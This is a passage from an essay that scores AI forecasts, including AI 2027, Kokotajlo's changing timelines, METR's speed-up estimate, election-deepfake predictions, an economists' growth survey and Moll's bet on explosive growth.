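| Leading company's annual rate of revenue in 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
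| Large US military contracts with AI companies | late 2026 | mid-2025 |
| China consolidates its AI projects | mid-2026 | had not happened by August 2026 |

The overall grade in February was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category before averaging across categories. Weighting every prediction equally instead gives 75 percent.

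In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Events may have moved closer to the forecast, but the authors had also changed the test by dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the clearest misses. The largest remaining error was about public opinion. They had expected AI to become much more prominent in people's minds, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. They wonder whether they chose the wrong survey. That is possible, but forecasters who grade their own work will be tempted by that explanation.

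#### Dates that moved in both directions

The authors have also kept changing their forecasts. The table shows those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author. Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | late 2029 |
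| April 2026 | The same | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The same | 2027 |

The spring change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the original models and judged their timelines too short, observes that the AI Futures Project moved towards FutureSearch's more conservative position during 2025 and then "snapped back". Good forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, but anyone who planned around these dates would have had to change plans twice in a year.

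METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single cause of the most recent change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and that this happened five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. A year earlier they had agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, so the two groups now agree on less than they did in their joint essay.

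A scenario that was running at 70 to 90 percent of its predicted pace in August and five months ahead in November sounds like a contradiction. The two figures measure different things, since the first averages many indicators and the second uses one. That one indicator is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be modest, even if it causes 80 percent of the increase, as METR guesses:

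1 + (1.3 − 1) × 0.8 = 1.24

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' own forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November at less than 4 percent. When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is probably wrong. The authors think the error is mainly in the model. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. If METR's estimate is too high, the February 2027 date is too early.

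Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people are overreacting. The 2027 forecast is the next big test of the rapid-change view and can be checked in about a year.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* in a similar way. It marks three of the major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. The best downloadable models are now only months behind the leading models.

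### Right about the technology, wrong about society

Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster through an earlier essay, "What 2026 Looks Like", which described year by year how AI might develop. He wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Kokotajlo's opponents Narayanan and Kapoor also call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". But they say its predictions about social effects mostly did not get even the direction right, and that Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them.

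The accuracy of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is impressive evidence that someone can forecast AI's capabilities, but weaker evidence that people generally do. Many people speculated about AI that year, and readers remember this essay because it turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's ability, because he was already well known when he published it and could not have hidden it if it failed.

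In the best-known failed forecast about AI's effects on society, many commentators expected deepfake videos and recordings to mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. People could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. One of the *AI 2027* authors has acknowledged that "AI propaganda hasn’t been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts.

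The study can include only fakes that somebody noticed, so it may have missed successful ones in private chat groups. It also doesn't measure how many votes the fakes changed. Still, if there had been enough fakes to decide elections, the study should have found more of them. The forecast for 2024 was wrong, but that is weak evidence about what much better video models could do in 2028.

People's attachment to chatbots surprised most observers. The 2013 film *Her* had told the story of a man who falls in love with an AI assistant, but no forecast named the effect, gave a date and persuaded anyone to prepare. Commentators had worried more about strangers using AI to manipulate people than about what people might come to feel for a product they had chosen.

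### Forecasts that are still open

The most systematic forecasts are too recent to score. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents first estimated how likely different levels of AI progress were by 2030. They then made economic forecasts, both without assuming any particular level of progress and assuming rapid progress.

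Economists, AI experts and superforecasters agreed more than the public debate would suggest. Economists gave a 61 percent chance that AI would make at least moderate progress, which includes completing five-day programming tasks and running partly autonomous laboratories. AI experts gave 62 percent and superforecasters 55 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the working paper behind these results, reports in its abstract that the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts.

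Economists gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI performs like a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Even under that scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5 percent, below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline and far below the 15.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The economists were not confident in their forecast, and their 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario ran from 1 to 7 percent.

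They expected a larger change in work. In the rapid scenario, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one falls from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

This survey is especially valuable because its design separates errors about AI progress from errors about AI's economic effect. If AI reaches the rapid scenario by 2030 and growth stays near 2.5 percent, the respondents will have underestimated the technology and, if anything, overestimated its economic effect. If AI makes only moderate progress and growth reaches 5 percent, the reverse will be true.

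Many other growth forecasts can't be scored this way. Most of the economists in Tom Cunningham's collection expect growth below 3 percent, but their forecasts cover different periods and use different measures. Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise US productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years "following widespread business adoption". If the gain doesn't appear, they can say that adoption isn't widespread yet. At the other extreme, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised allowing for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

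#### Moll's bet

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the exact terms of Moll's bet. The fast-growth side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure the rise from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered to 100, it would have grown by nearly 18 percent, but that growth wouldn't win the bet.

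The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth. Moll staked $40,000 against it and Andrew Ho $200,000. The fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent:

60,000 / (60,000 + 240,000) = 0.20

MacAskill can therefore like the bet even if he thinks explosive growth is unlikely. He may need to put the probability of such growth well above 20 percent, though, because he would collect his winnings after most people had suddenly become richer and the money mattered less.

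The result may also be weaker evidence than the stakes suggest. Suppose the believers think growth has a 30 percent chance of reaching 15 percent, and the sceptics think the chance is 5 percent. Growth below 15 percent would favour the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.4, because they gave it a 95 percent chance and the believers gave it 70 percent. Growth of 15 percent or more would favour the believers by a factor of six.

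### Is there a pattern?

Forecasters may tend to underestimate what AI can do, as they did with the proofs of 2026. They may also overestimate its effects on society, as in the forecasts about election deepfakes and Hinton's remark about radiologists.

Some forecasts for 2025 show the opposite pattern, overestimating AI's capability and underestimating its commercial success. *AI 2027* expected too high a score on SWE-bench that year. So did respondents to an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analyses in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* They expected a score of 88 percent by December, and the best model reached 81. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned. The evidence that people underestimate capability comes mostly from 2026, and much of it from mathematics.

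The record of forecasts about social effects is a little clearer. Forecasters misjudged both which effects would come first and how large they would be. These errors fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects depend on how people respond and are harder to predict than the technology, but they give no reason to expect the next surprise to be small.

So few cases can't support a strong conclusion. If eight forecasts each had an even chance of fitting the pattern, six or more would fit about 14 percent of the time by luck. The real cases are even weaker evidence, because several come from the same authors and people remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong.

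Forecasts also differ in how soon they can be checked. A prediction of upheaval by 2027 could be proved wrong within a year or so, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years can be confirmed only in the 2070s. A forecaster who predicts every year that nothing dramatic will happen can also build up an excellent record and still miss a dramatic change when it comes.
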